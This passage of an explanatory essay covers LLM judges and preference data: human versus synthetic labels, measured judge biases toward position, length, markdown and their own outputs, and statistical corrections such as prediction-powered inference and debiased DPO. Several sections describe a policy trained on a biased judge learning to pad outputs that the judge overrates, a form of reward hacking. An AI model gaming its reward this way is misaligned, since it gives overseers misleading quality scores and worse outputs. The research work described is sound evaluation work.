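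Reddit votes also depend on humor and on how many people happen to see a comment, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. The gap remained even though the researchers had restricted SHP to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, and used one pair per post. Lee and colleagues similarly found that neither human nor synthetic labels on SHP produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. Since the synthetic labels failed too, the comments themselves may be part of the problem.

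Careful annotation doesn't guarantee a useful dataset either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores across a range of benchmarks. It scored 56.8 beforehand. Training on datasets labelled by people gave scores between 51.5 and 58.1, and three of the six lowered the model's score. Training on synthetic datasets gave scores between 56.9 and 61.0.

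The lowest score came from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes made the model better at following instructions but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, perhaps because the volunteers liked more toxic answers. Dataset size was also a poor predictor of performance. HelpSteer, a human dataset with 9,270 examples, did as well as one with 158,530. Its annotators had rated several qualities of each answer separately.

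HelpSteer did less well in a later comparison. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models on five open datasets with identical settings. HelpSteer raised Llama's average score from 50.1 to 50.4, while UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, raised it to 51.4. HelpSteer's human labels may not explain the smaller gain, because the dataset is small and a model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

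Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it scored the recorded winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the labels it disagreed with aren't necessarily wrong. But the check gives no evidence that the human labels were more reliable than the synthetic ones.

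### What else could explain the synthetic lead

The two kinds of data in the fixed-budget experiment differed in more than who labelled them, so the results don't establish that a dollar spent on a judge's labels is worth more than a dollar spent on people's.

Most importantly, the two datasets contained different outputs. The synthetic conversations imitated the format of the dataset that supplied the test prompts, and the researchers filtered them to similar lengths, about 180 tokens on average. HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens. A model trained on the synthetic data was therefore trained on conversations like those in the test. It also learned to imitate a model that other developers had already trained to follow instructions, the effect Sharma and colleagues described. The win rates were measured after both training stages, so they don't separate the value of the judge's choices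 from the value of the outputs it chose between. Lee and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels on the same outputs and found no advantage for either on summaries or helpfulness.

The amount of training differed too. Each stage went through the data twice in batches of 16, so the model was updated about 38 times with 307 human examples and 4,900 times with 39,200 synthetic ones. The flat part of the human curve may be partly because 38 updates are too few to turn a raw language model into an assistant. A developer with 307 good labels would probably start from a model that already follows instructions, a case the study doesn't cover.

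A model also judged the outcome. Random errors by this judge would push all the win rates towards 50%, so the real lead would be larger than the measured one. The judge could create a false lead only by favouring the style of the synthetic-trained models, and there is some reason to suspect this on summarisation. The judge that scored the models had similar instructions to the judge that labelled the synthetic data. Both were told to give less weight to polished prose and to the tone of the original post, which the human annotators may well have cared about. The scoring judge also had to reject summaries longer than the post, which penalises a model that hasn't yet learned when to stop.

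The study checked the judge against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task, which is too few to rule out such a bias. If half of those comparisons came from human-trained models and half from synthetic-trained ones, the judge's agreement rate for each group would be based on 25 comparisons and uncertain by about 18 percentage points. A second, larger judge, tried on thousands of comparisons, agreed with the first on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of the summarisation ones. The persistent gap on summarisation is therefore the less certain of the two main results. Having people compare the finished models' summaries side by side could settle it fairly cheaply.

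The estimated price of human data probably has little effect on the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per example, and the pattern held. A wider range would probably not change it either. Suppose synthetic data reaches its best helpfulness score at $400. Human data needs more than 769 examples to match that score, so it would do better at equal cost only if each example cost less than about $0.52, or less than $0.04 if it needs 10,000 examples. The $0.67 that Lee and colleagues estimated is above both limits. If human labels cost $10 each, as Lambert says some do, the largest human dataset would cost $100,000 instead of $13,000.

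The price assumed for human data does not apply when a developer's task resembles one of the study's human datasets, because the developer can download 10,000 human examples for free. The choice then depends only on which data trains the better model. For helpfulness with Llama or Qwen, that was the human data.

The model that wrote the synthetic data and the models that learned from it were all small, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way. Writing accounts for so little of the cost that using a better model that cost ten times as much per token would make a synthetic helpfulness example only about 13% more expensive. If its outputs were better, the plateau would probably be higher, and human data would need to be better or more plentiful to reach it. However, the judge would have to choose between two stronger answers, which is harder.

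## Why a judge's bias cannot be found from its own labels

Having a judge vote many times on each pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did, reduces random error, or mistakes that vary from one vote to the next. If a judge picks the better of two summaries 70% of the time and each vote is independent, the majority of 31 votes will be right about 99% of the time.

Extra votes don't reduce bias, which pushes every vote the same way. If the better summary is the shorter one and the judge favors longer summaries, it might pick the better one only 40% of the time. The majority of 31 votes would then be right about 13% of the time, so voting makes the label worse. Labelling more pairs doesn't help either, because the judge has the same bias on all of them and the policy learns to write longer summaries.

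A judge can therefore be very consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability, but Qwen chose one position in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini did so in about 63%.

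Inconsistency can be a sign of bias too. If a judge picks answer a with probability p regardless of order, and its verdicts vary only by chance, swapping the order changes the winner with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of open models reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and the Gemma judge on 78.8%. Random error alone can't explain rates that high.

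### Biases differ from judge to judge

Researchers usually measure a bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change even if the prompt stayed the same, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also sent each original prompt twice. If 12% of verdicts change when the answers swap places and 4% change when the prompt is repeated, the bias is 8 percentage points. The five 2026 language models they tested hardly reacted to a swap. But all five showed a bias, apparently against padding, when the researchers added extra words to the better answer, even though the prompt told the models to ignore length.

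In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of answers with the same content, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In some pairs one answer was longer, and in others one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
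|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

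The length results conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used pairs of ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A judge that favors useful detail and penalizes padding could show no overall correlation and still be biased on particular kinds of pair.

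The way a developer reads the verdict also affects the result. Lee and colleagues read it from the first token of the judge's answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin their reply with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token of these replies, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Across all these pairs, the first-token verdicts reversed 89.7% of the time when the answers were swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the tests, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss this bias.

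Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are better. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others, but these scores mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, both Qwen and Yi favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, and Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

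A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. The judges chose these nearly as often, which accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied widely. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, it was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.3 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

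Telling a judge whose work it is rating can cause a similar bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. A developer can prevent this bias by hiding whose work it is.

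A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its biases. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models that were both right on about 83% of ordinary pairs. With misleading cues added, such as extra length or a confident tone, one model got 11% of its previously correct pairs wrong and the other 23%.

### Debiasing prompts can help or harm

Asking a judge to reason step by step reduced its preference for markdown in some of Soumik's tests, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. None of the strategies Soumik tested reduced length bias in every judge. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning also had mixed effects on self-preference and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

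The best strategy also depended on the test. Soumik combined reasoning, a rubric and judging the answers in both orders into one procedure. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human preference labels, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks more attractive, it lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Part of the harm came from recording a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. This was sometimes correct on MT-Bench, where about a quarter of the human labels were ties. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counted as an error. Using both orders without the other changes cut GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%.

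This matters less when the labels are for training, since a 50-50 soft label doesn't train the model toward the wrong preference. Such a label also discards little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a judge's first verdict matched the reference on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it later reversed that verdict, compared with 60% to 69% of the others.

### Two explanations for the same verdicts

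Soumik could measure bias because the answers in each pair had the same content, and Roytburg and colleagues could because they knew which answers were wrong. A developer labelling new outputs usually has only the judge's verdicts. It may seem possible to estimate the bias from those, by adding a term for length or style to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work. Their model of the judge is

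P(a preferred to b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c · (x_a − x_b) + κ)

Answer a comes first, and θ is an answer's true quality. The feature x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the bonus the judge gives for elaboration, and κ is the advantage of coming first. The feature is elaboration instead of word count because GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers but penalised obvious filler.

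Now raise every answer's quality by δ times its feature, and lower c by δ. The expression inside σ, leaving out κ, becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b)

The terms with δ cancel, leaving the expression unchanged. The probability of every possible verdict is therefore the same as before.

For example, suppose a terse answer has a quality of 1.0, an elaborate one has a quality of 0.5, and the judge's bonus is 1. Setting δ to 1 gives a second explanation.

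| | Biased judge | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the terse answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quality of the elaborate answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bonus for elaboration, c | 1 | 0 |
| Terse answer as the judge sees it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Elaborate answer as the judge sees it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the elaborate answer wins, ignoring order | 62% | 62% |

A developer should train the policy to write the terse answer in the first case and the elaborate one in the second. Repeating the comparison or comparing both answers with a third doesn't help, because the judge assigns the answers the same two qualities, 1.0 and 1.5, in both cases.

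Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open models. They fixed c at different values, refitted everything else and compared the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model explains the verdicts. It was the same to four decimal places at every value of c, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so it confirms the proof but adds nothing new about these judges.

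A program that fits the model will still report a value for c, because it also uses a prior, a penalty that favours small values of θ, c and κ. The prior then determines how the judge's preference is divided between quality and bias. With Xu and colleagues' settings and 30 answers, half of them elaborate, the program would attribute about 99% of the average gap between elaborate and terse answers to bias. Using this correction therefore amounts to assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average.

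Position bias, κ, is different because it depends on the order of the answers, which a developer can swap without changing the answers themselves. Suppose answer a wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. In log-odds, the scale that σ converts into probabilities, these rates are 1 and 0. Swapping the order changes only the sign of κ, so θ_a − θ_b + c · (x_a − x_b) is their average, 0.5, and κ is half their difference, also 0.5. This method needs no outside labels to estimate κ, but the average still includes any preference for elaboration.

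### When the correction helps

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers whose quality they controlled. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They made about half the answers elaborate by adding authoritative-sounding clauses that had no content. Fifteen judges compared answers within sets of 30, and each set included five answers with no false statements. The table gives recall, the share of those five that ended up in the top five.

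| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

Five judges that could recognise good answers but favoured elaboration improved by 20 to 32 points with the correction. Only Llama and Qwen judged enough sets to make their individual gains statistically significant. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which is not in the table, found only 12% of the best answers and did no better with the correction, because its verdicts were only weakly related to quality.

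Seven judges, including the frontier models in the study, found all five answers without correction, so correction could not improve their scores. They could still have been biased. DeepSeek-V4-flash, one of the seven, had an estimated bonus for elaboration of 0.63, which was apparently too small to push a worse answer into the top five. The task was also fairly easy, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set. A frontier judge could still make biased choices between answers that are closer in quality.

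### When the correction hurts

The correction worked on the Moon answers because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. In real data, elaborate answers are often better. Suppose they are on average 1 point better and the judge's bias adds another 0.5, so the judge scores them 1.5 points higher. The correction removes nearly all of that gap, including the real advantage, so the error grows from 0.5 points to about 1. With a bias of 2 points, the same correction would reduce the error from 2 points to about 1.

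Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The correction became less useful as the correlation between elaboration and quality rose, and it did harm once that correlation passed 0.22 with a weak bias or 0.60 with a strong one, so there is no single safe threshold.

They also tried the correction on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored. Longer summaries tended to get higher scores, and correcting for length cut recall from 52% to 43%. The correction also hurt slightly on Nectar, but this is weaker evidence because Nectar's answers were ranked by GPT-4, which may itself reward detail. Of the two discharge summaries, B is longer because it mentions the nodule, and a correction for length would count that against it.

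### Checking against trusted labels

A developer can use trusted labels to check whether a correction is likely to help. Xu and colleagues propose fitting the judge's verdicts with and without the correction, then comparing both versions with a small set of trusted labels. The developer uses the correction only if the corrected version agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

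The researchers tested this check on 60 sets of answers, drawing 100 new samples of trusted labels for each. With five labels, the check approved a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. However, the 100 decisions for each set are related, so the effective sample size is 60 sets, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% of sets.

A check with ten labels avoids most of the harm but also rejects many useful corrections. On sets where the correction would have helped, it passed the check only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40. Average recall on those sets was 70% with ten labels and 76% with 40, compared with 61% for no correction and 85% for always correcting. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, ten labels would cost about $7 and 40 about $27.

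The check assumes that the trusted labels don't have the same bias as the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply these labels, but if that model also favoured elaboration, the check could lead a developer to reject a needed correction. The labelled pairs must also resemble the rest of the data. A developer can reuse the result for later batches instead of repeating the check, but only while the relationship between style and quality stays the same.

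With more trusted labels, a developer can estimate the correction itself. Other estimators combine trusted and model labels directly. In another test, Xu and colleagues used LLMBar's human labels to fit a correction for GPT-4o-mini's preferences about length and formatting. The correction raised agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one group of misleading pairs. On ordinary pairs, agreement stayed about the same (94% before, 93% after).

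### Showing the same content in two styles

The other remedy needs no trusted labels. The developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and has the judge compare the two. Both versions have the same θ, so quality cancels and only c and κ remain. After the developer removes κ by swapping the order, a win rate of 73% for the elaborate version means c is 1. The alternative explanation from the proof fails here because it would require two versions of the same answer to differ in quality.

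Xu and colleagues tested this with the same four open models by moving c up to 1 in either direction from its best estimate and measuring how much the log-likelihood changed. The log-likelihood didn't change at all when each version could have its own quality. When the two versions had to share one quality, it changed by 10.8 with eight pieces of content and by 172.7 with 40. More data therefore helps once the comparisons include the same content in both styles.

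This method assumes that rewriting changes only the style. If the longer version explains a medical term that the reader doesn't know, it is better, and the method will count that improvement as bias. Rewriting by a model can also change the content by accident. Zhou and colleagues took 500 pairs and had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. A second model agreed with the original human preference on only 291 of the rewritten pairs, though it may have disagreed on some of the other pairs before the rewrite.

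The method also assumes that the judge gives the same bonus for style on every topic. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown for maths answers but had no overall preference for it in creative writing. A developer who measured c on maths answers and applied it to stories would correct for a bias the judge doesn't have there.

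## Combining many model labels with a few human labels

Xu and colleagues used trusted labels to decide whether to correct a judge for one known bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can use trusted labels to correct a judge's average score for every bias at once, including biases nobody has noticed.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its model's discharge summaries its doctors would accept. The doctors check 200 summaries picked at random and accept 70%. A judge accepts 78% of the same 200, so its rate is 8 points too high. The judge then accepts 80% of another 10,000 summaries. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimate of 72%.

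Let h be a doctor's label and g the judge's score, each 1 for an acceptable summary and 0 for an unacceptable one. Both labels exist for n summaries, and only the judge's score exists for the other N. The estimate is

(average of g over the N) − (average of g − h over the n)

Rearranging this and adding a weight λ gives

(average of h over the n) + λ · [(average of g over the N) − (average of g over the n)]

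With λ = 1, this is the same calculation as before: 70 + (80 − 78) = 72.

The second version shows why a biased judge doesn't bias the estimate. The judge's scores enter only as a difference between two averages, and its bias raises both by the same expected amount, so the bias cancels. The remaining difference is evidence of how the doctors' sample differs from the other summaries. The judge accepted slightly fewer of the doctors' 200 summaries than of the rest, so those 200 were probably a little worse than usual and the doctors' 70% is probably a little low. The bias cancels for any fixed λ, but only if the 200 summaries are a random sample from the same pool as the others. If the doctors checked only summaries that looked suspicious, it might not cancel.

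The best λ is the one that gives the estimate the lowest variance. Let s² be the variance of the human labels, t² the variance of the judge's scores and r the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is

λ²t²/N + (s² − 2λrst + λ²t²)/n

The first term is random error in the judge's average over the large set, and the second is random error in the correction. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = (rs/t) · N/(N + n). Substituting that value gives the lowest variance:

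(s²/n) · (1 − r² · N/(N + n))

The doctors' labels alone would give a variance of s²/n. With n = 200, N = 10,000 and r = 0.7, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.49 × 0.98, or about 0.52. Without the judge, the doctors would have to label about 385 summaries (200/0.52) to get the same precision. In the hospital's case, the best λ is about 0.79, and the 95% confidence interval shrinks from ±6.4 points to ±4.6.

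The table shows how many human labels 200 are worth at other correlations and with other numbers of judged summaries.

| Correlation r | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 216 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 253 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 338 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 615 | 971 | 1,053 |

At most correlations, judging more than a few thousand summaries adds little. A better judge adds much more, but only if its scores correlate more closely with the doctors'. The formula doesn't include the judge's bias, so a judge that gives every summary two marks too many is as useful as one that gives the right marks.

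The weight λ matters most when the judge is poor. In the hospital's case, if r were only 0.2, subtracting the judge's full error (λ = 1) would add so much noise that the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 140 human labels alone, even though the hospital has 200. With the best λ, it would be as precise as one from 208.

### Why a judge rarely does more than double the labels

A correlation of 0.7 is close to the limit when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

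Their theorem compares the model's accuracy b, the share of its answers that are right, with the judge's agreement rate, the share of answers on which its verdict is correct. The theorem assumes that the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than b.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that when both scores are yes or no, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the estimate above with the best λ. This part relies on the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. A judge can therefore increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²).

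The second part shows that r² can't exceed 1/2. Three numbers fully describe how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth: the model's accuracy, the share of right answers the judge passes and the share of wrong answers it fails. Dorner and colleagues hold the accuracy and the agreement rate fixed and vary the share of wrong answers the judge fails. The correlation is strongest when that share is 0% or 100%. If the judge fails none of the wrong answers, r² is at most 1/9. If it fails all of them, r² can approach 1/2, but only when the agreement rate equals the model's accuracy and both approach 100%.

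For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge grades 900 of them correctly. In the best case, the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, and its 100 mistakes are right answers that it also marks as wrong. Half of the 200 answers it marks as wrong are then actually right. Here r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model improves but the judge becomes no more accurate, the judge still makes at least one mistake for every wrong answer from the model.

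High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a judge that passed 90% of them at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no bias on average. But its verdicts would have zero correlation with the truth, so it would save no human labels.

Skipping the correction is even riskier, because a weak judge can rank models that are better than it in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 plus ten more. Model A scores 95 because it shares the judge's remaining 15 mistakes. Model B is more accurate but scores 90 because it shares only ten. Dorner and colleagues found a milder effect with real models. When Llama 3 70B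 supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably. A judge's bias can differ from one model to the next, so a developer has to measure it again for each.

### When a judge can save more

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model, and the limit rises. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make each human label worth up to eight. Checking a summary against a hospital report may be much easier than writing one. A specialised judge with plenty of training data, or a strong judge evaluating a much weaker model, could also exceed the factor of two.

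In practice, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a factor above two. With yes-or-no scores on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, some factors came close to two but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it applies equally to newer models than these.

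A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using probabilities helped in every case on MMLU. The factor rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which is slightly weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger. A similar theorem covers graded scores, but it applies only to prediction-powered inference, so it doesn't rule out a better method.

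Splitting the test by subject could also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor did not exceed two on any of MMLU's 57 subjects. It exceeded two on six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and on one when Llama 3.1 405B did.

### Which metrics save the most

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the savings in machine translation. They used data from WMT, an annual translation competition, in which people had scored the output of 11 to 17 systems on the same texts. The aim was to estimate how much better one system is than another, so for each text they calculated the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their scores from an automatic metric. The squared correlation between these differences is the share of human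 labels that the metric saves when it scores a very large number of texts.

The table shows the most useful metric for each of five language pairs, along with BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. MetricX and the COMET metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

| Language pair | Most useful metric | Labels saved | Saved by BLEU |
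|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The largest saving, 18.6%, makes 100 human labels only as useful as about 123. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, saved 9.0% on English to Chinese and 6.2% on Japanese to English, about half to two-thirds of what the best metric saved.

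The savings are small partly because differences between systems are hard to predict. The average correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems. It was still better to have people score both systems on the same texts, because this removes variation in how hard the texts are. Using different texts for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

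A metric that ranks systems well may save few human labels. COMET-20 matched the human ranking of English-to-German systems better than any other metric on two standard measures, but it came tenth in labels saved. This can happen because the saving depends on how well a metric predicts people's scores for individual texts, while a ranking uses each system's average over many texts. A developer choosing a judge to save labels should therefore use the labelled sample to check how well the judge's scores correlate with people's on individual outputs.

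The correction was worthwhile even where the savings were small. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

Very small samples need more care, because the developer has to estimate λ and the variances from the same few labels. In simulations with 20 human labels, the usual significance test found a difference where none existed in up to 12.3% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores to see how large a difference chance alone produces, stayed close to 5%. It doesn't require the estimate to follow a normal distribution, but it does require the differences to be spread symmetrically around their mean.

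### Buying true labels or comparisons

So far, each human label has been a full judgement of one output. People can also say which of two model-made labels is closer to the truth, which is cheaper. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a feedback budget between full judgements and these preferences. Each preference compares two labels for the same item, such as two models' scores for one summary, rather than two summaries.

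Suppose a preference costs 1 and a true label costs ρ. The budget B then limits the purchases to

ρ · (number of true labels) + (number of preferences) ≤ B

A true label also reveals which pseudo-label was closer, so nobody needs to buy both for the same item. Dong and colleagues prove that the best plan includes some preferences if

ρ > (information gained from a true label) / (information gained from a preference)

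Here, information means how much the label reduces the unexplained variation that makes the final estimate uncertain, beyond what the free pseudo-labels already explain. If a true label adds ten units of information and a preference adds two, preferences are worth buying once a true label costs more than five times as much as a preference.

Preferences can't entirely replace true labels. Suppose two models score a message's politeness as 12 and 15 out of 25, and a person says 12 is closer. The true score must be below 13.5, but it could be 13 or 2. Dong and colleagues show that unless the preferences contain all the information the true labels would add, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

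Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), uses a pilot set of true labels to estimate how the variance of the final result depends on the share of each kind of label. It then searches for the shares that minimise this variance within the budget. People supply labels in those shares, and PCAL combines them with the pseudo-labels using a more general version of the correction above. A second version also uses each item's features to decide which kind of label to buy for it.

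Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", using pseudo-labels from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. Both versions gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and all the intervals contained the reference value about as often as intended. In theory, with enough data, PCAL should do at least about as well as using only true labels, even if its internal predictions are poor.

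The test favoured preferences in two ways. Each preference between pseudo-labels was derived from the human ratings instead of a new human comparison, so it was always correct, whereas a person making a quick comparison would sometimes be wrong. The researchers also assumed that a true label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. The pilot set is another obstacle for a small project, because it took 1,000 true labels that PCAL didn't reuse in the final estimate.

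### From estimating to training

These methods estimate an average over existing outputs. Training shifts the policy's outputs toward those the judge overrates.

Suppose 10% of the hospital's summaries are padded with reassuring phrases. The judge accepts all of these, but the doctors would accept only 30%. The judge and the doctors both accept 70% of the rest. Overall, the judge accepts 73% and the doctors would accept 66%, so a labelled sample would show an error of about 7 points. If training on the judge's scores then raises the share of padded summaries to 80%, the judge accepts 94%. Subtracting the old error gives 87%, but the doctors would accept only 38%.

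Subtracting 7 points from every score during training wouldn't have prevented this. It lowers padded and plain summaries equally, so the policy still earns more for padding. To change what the policy learns, the developer has to correct the training loss instead of the average score:

(average loss with the judge's labels over the N pairs) + (average over the n pairs of the loss with the human label − the loss with the judge's label)

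For any given policy, this is an unbiased estimate of the loss that human labels on all the pairs would give.

The correction is simple for DPO. Let m be the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, so that a larger m means the policy has moved further towards output a and away from output b. The loss is −log σ(m) if a is labelled as better and −log σ(−m) if b is. When the person and the judge agree, the two losses cancel and the correction is zero. When the person chooses a and the judge chooses b, the correction is −m, which rewards the policy for moving towards a. With 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, each disagreement has a weight of 1/200, which is 50 times the 1/10,000 weight of a judge's label, because each disagreement in the sample stands for about 50 in the full set.

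In this basic version, the term −m has no lower limit, so the policy can keep reducing its loss by memorising the few pairs on which the person and the judge disagreed. A developer would need to stop training early or cap m to prevent this.

Researchers have begun to build related corrections into training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes a debiased form of DPO that uses both human and model labels. It also proposes a method that estimates the probability of each preference directly, without assuming a reward model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) deals instead with errors in the preference model or the reference policy. Its estimate of how often people would prefer one policy's outputs remains accurate if either is right, and its experiments tested errors in each.

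Some of the most direct evidence comes from image generation, where *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) used a small set of human labels to correct a large set of synthetic ones. Across several image models and sources of synthetic labels, the corrected training did better than training on the uncorrected synthetic labels. It was also competitive with DPO on human labels alone, while using substantially fewer human labels. The gains were largest where the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences. This suggests the correction would have helped little in Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, where synthetic labels already worked about as well as human ones. It could help more with a judge that strongly favours padded answers.

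The approach is less developed for agents that use a judge to score and improve their own work. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects a judge's evaluations of rankings but leaves corrected feedback for agents to future work. It also lists its heavy reliance on human labels as a major drawback.

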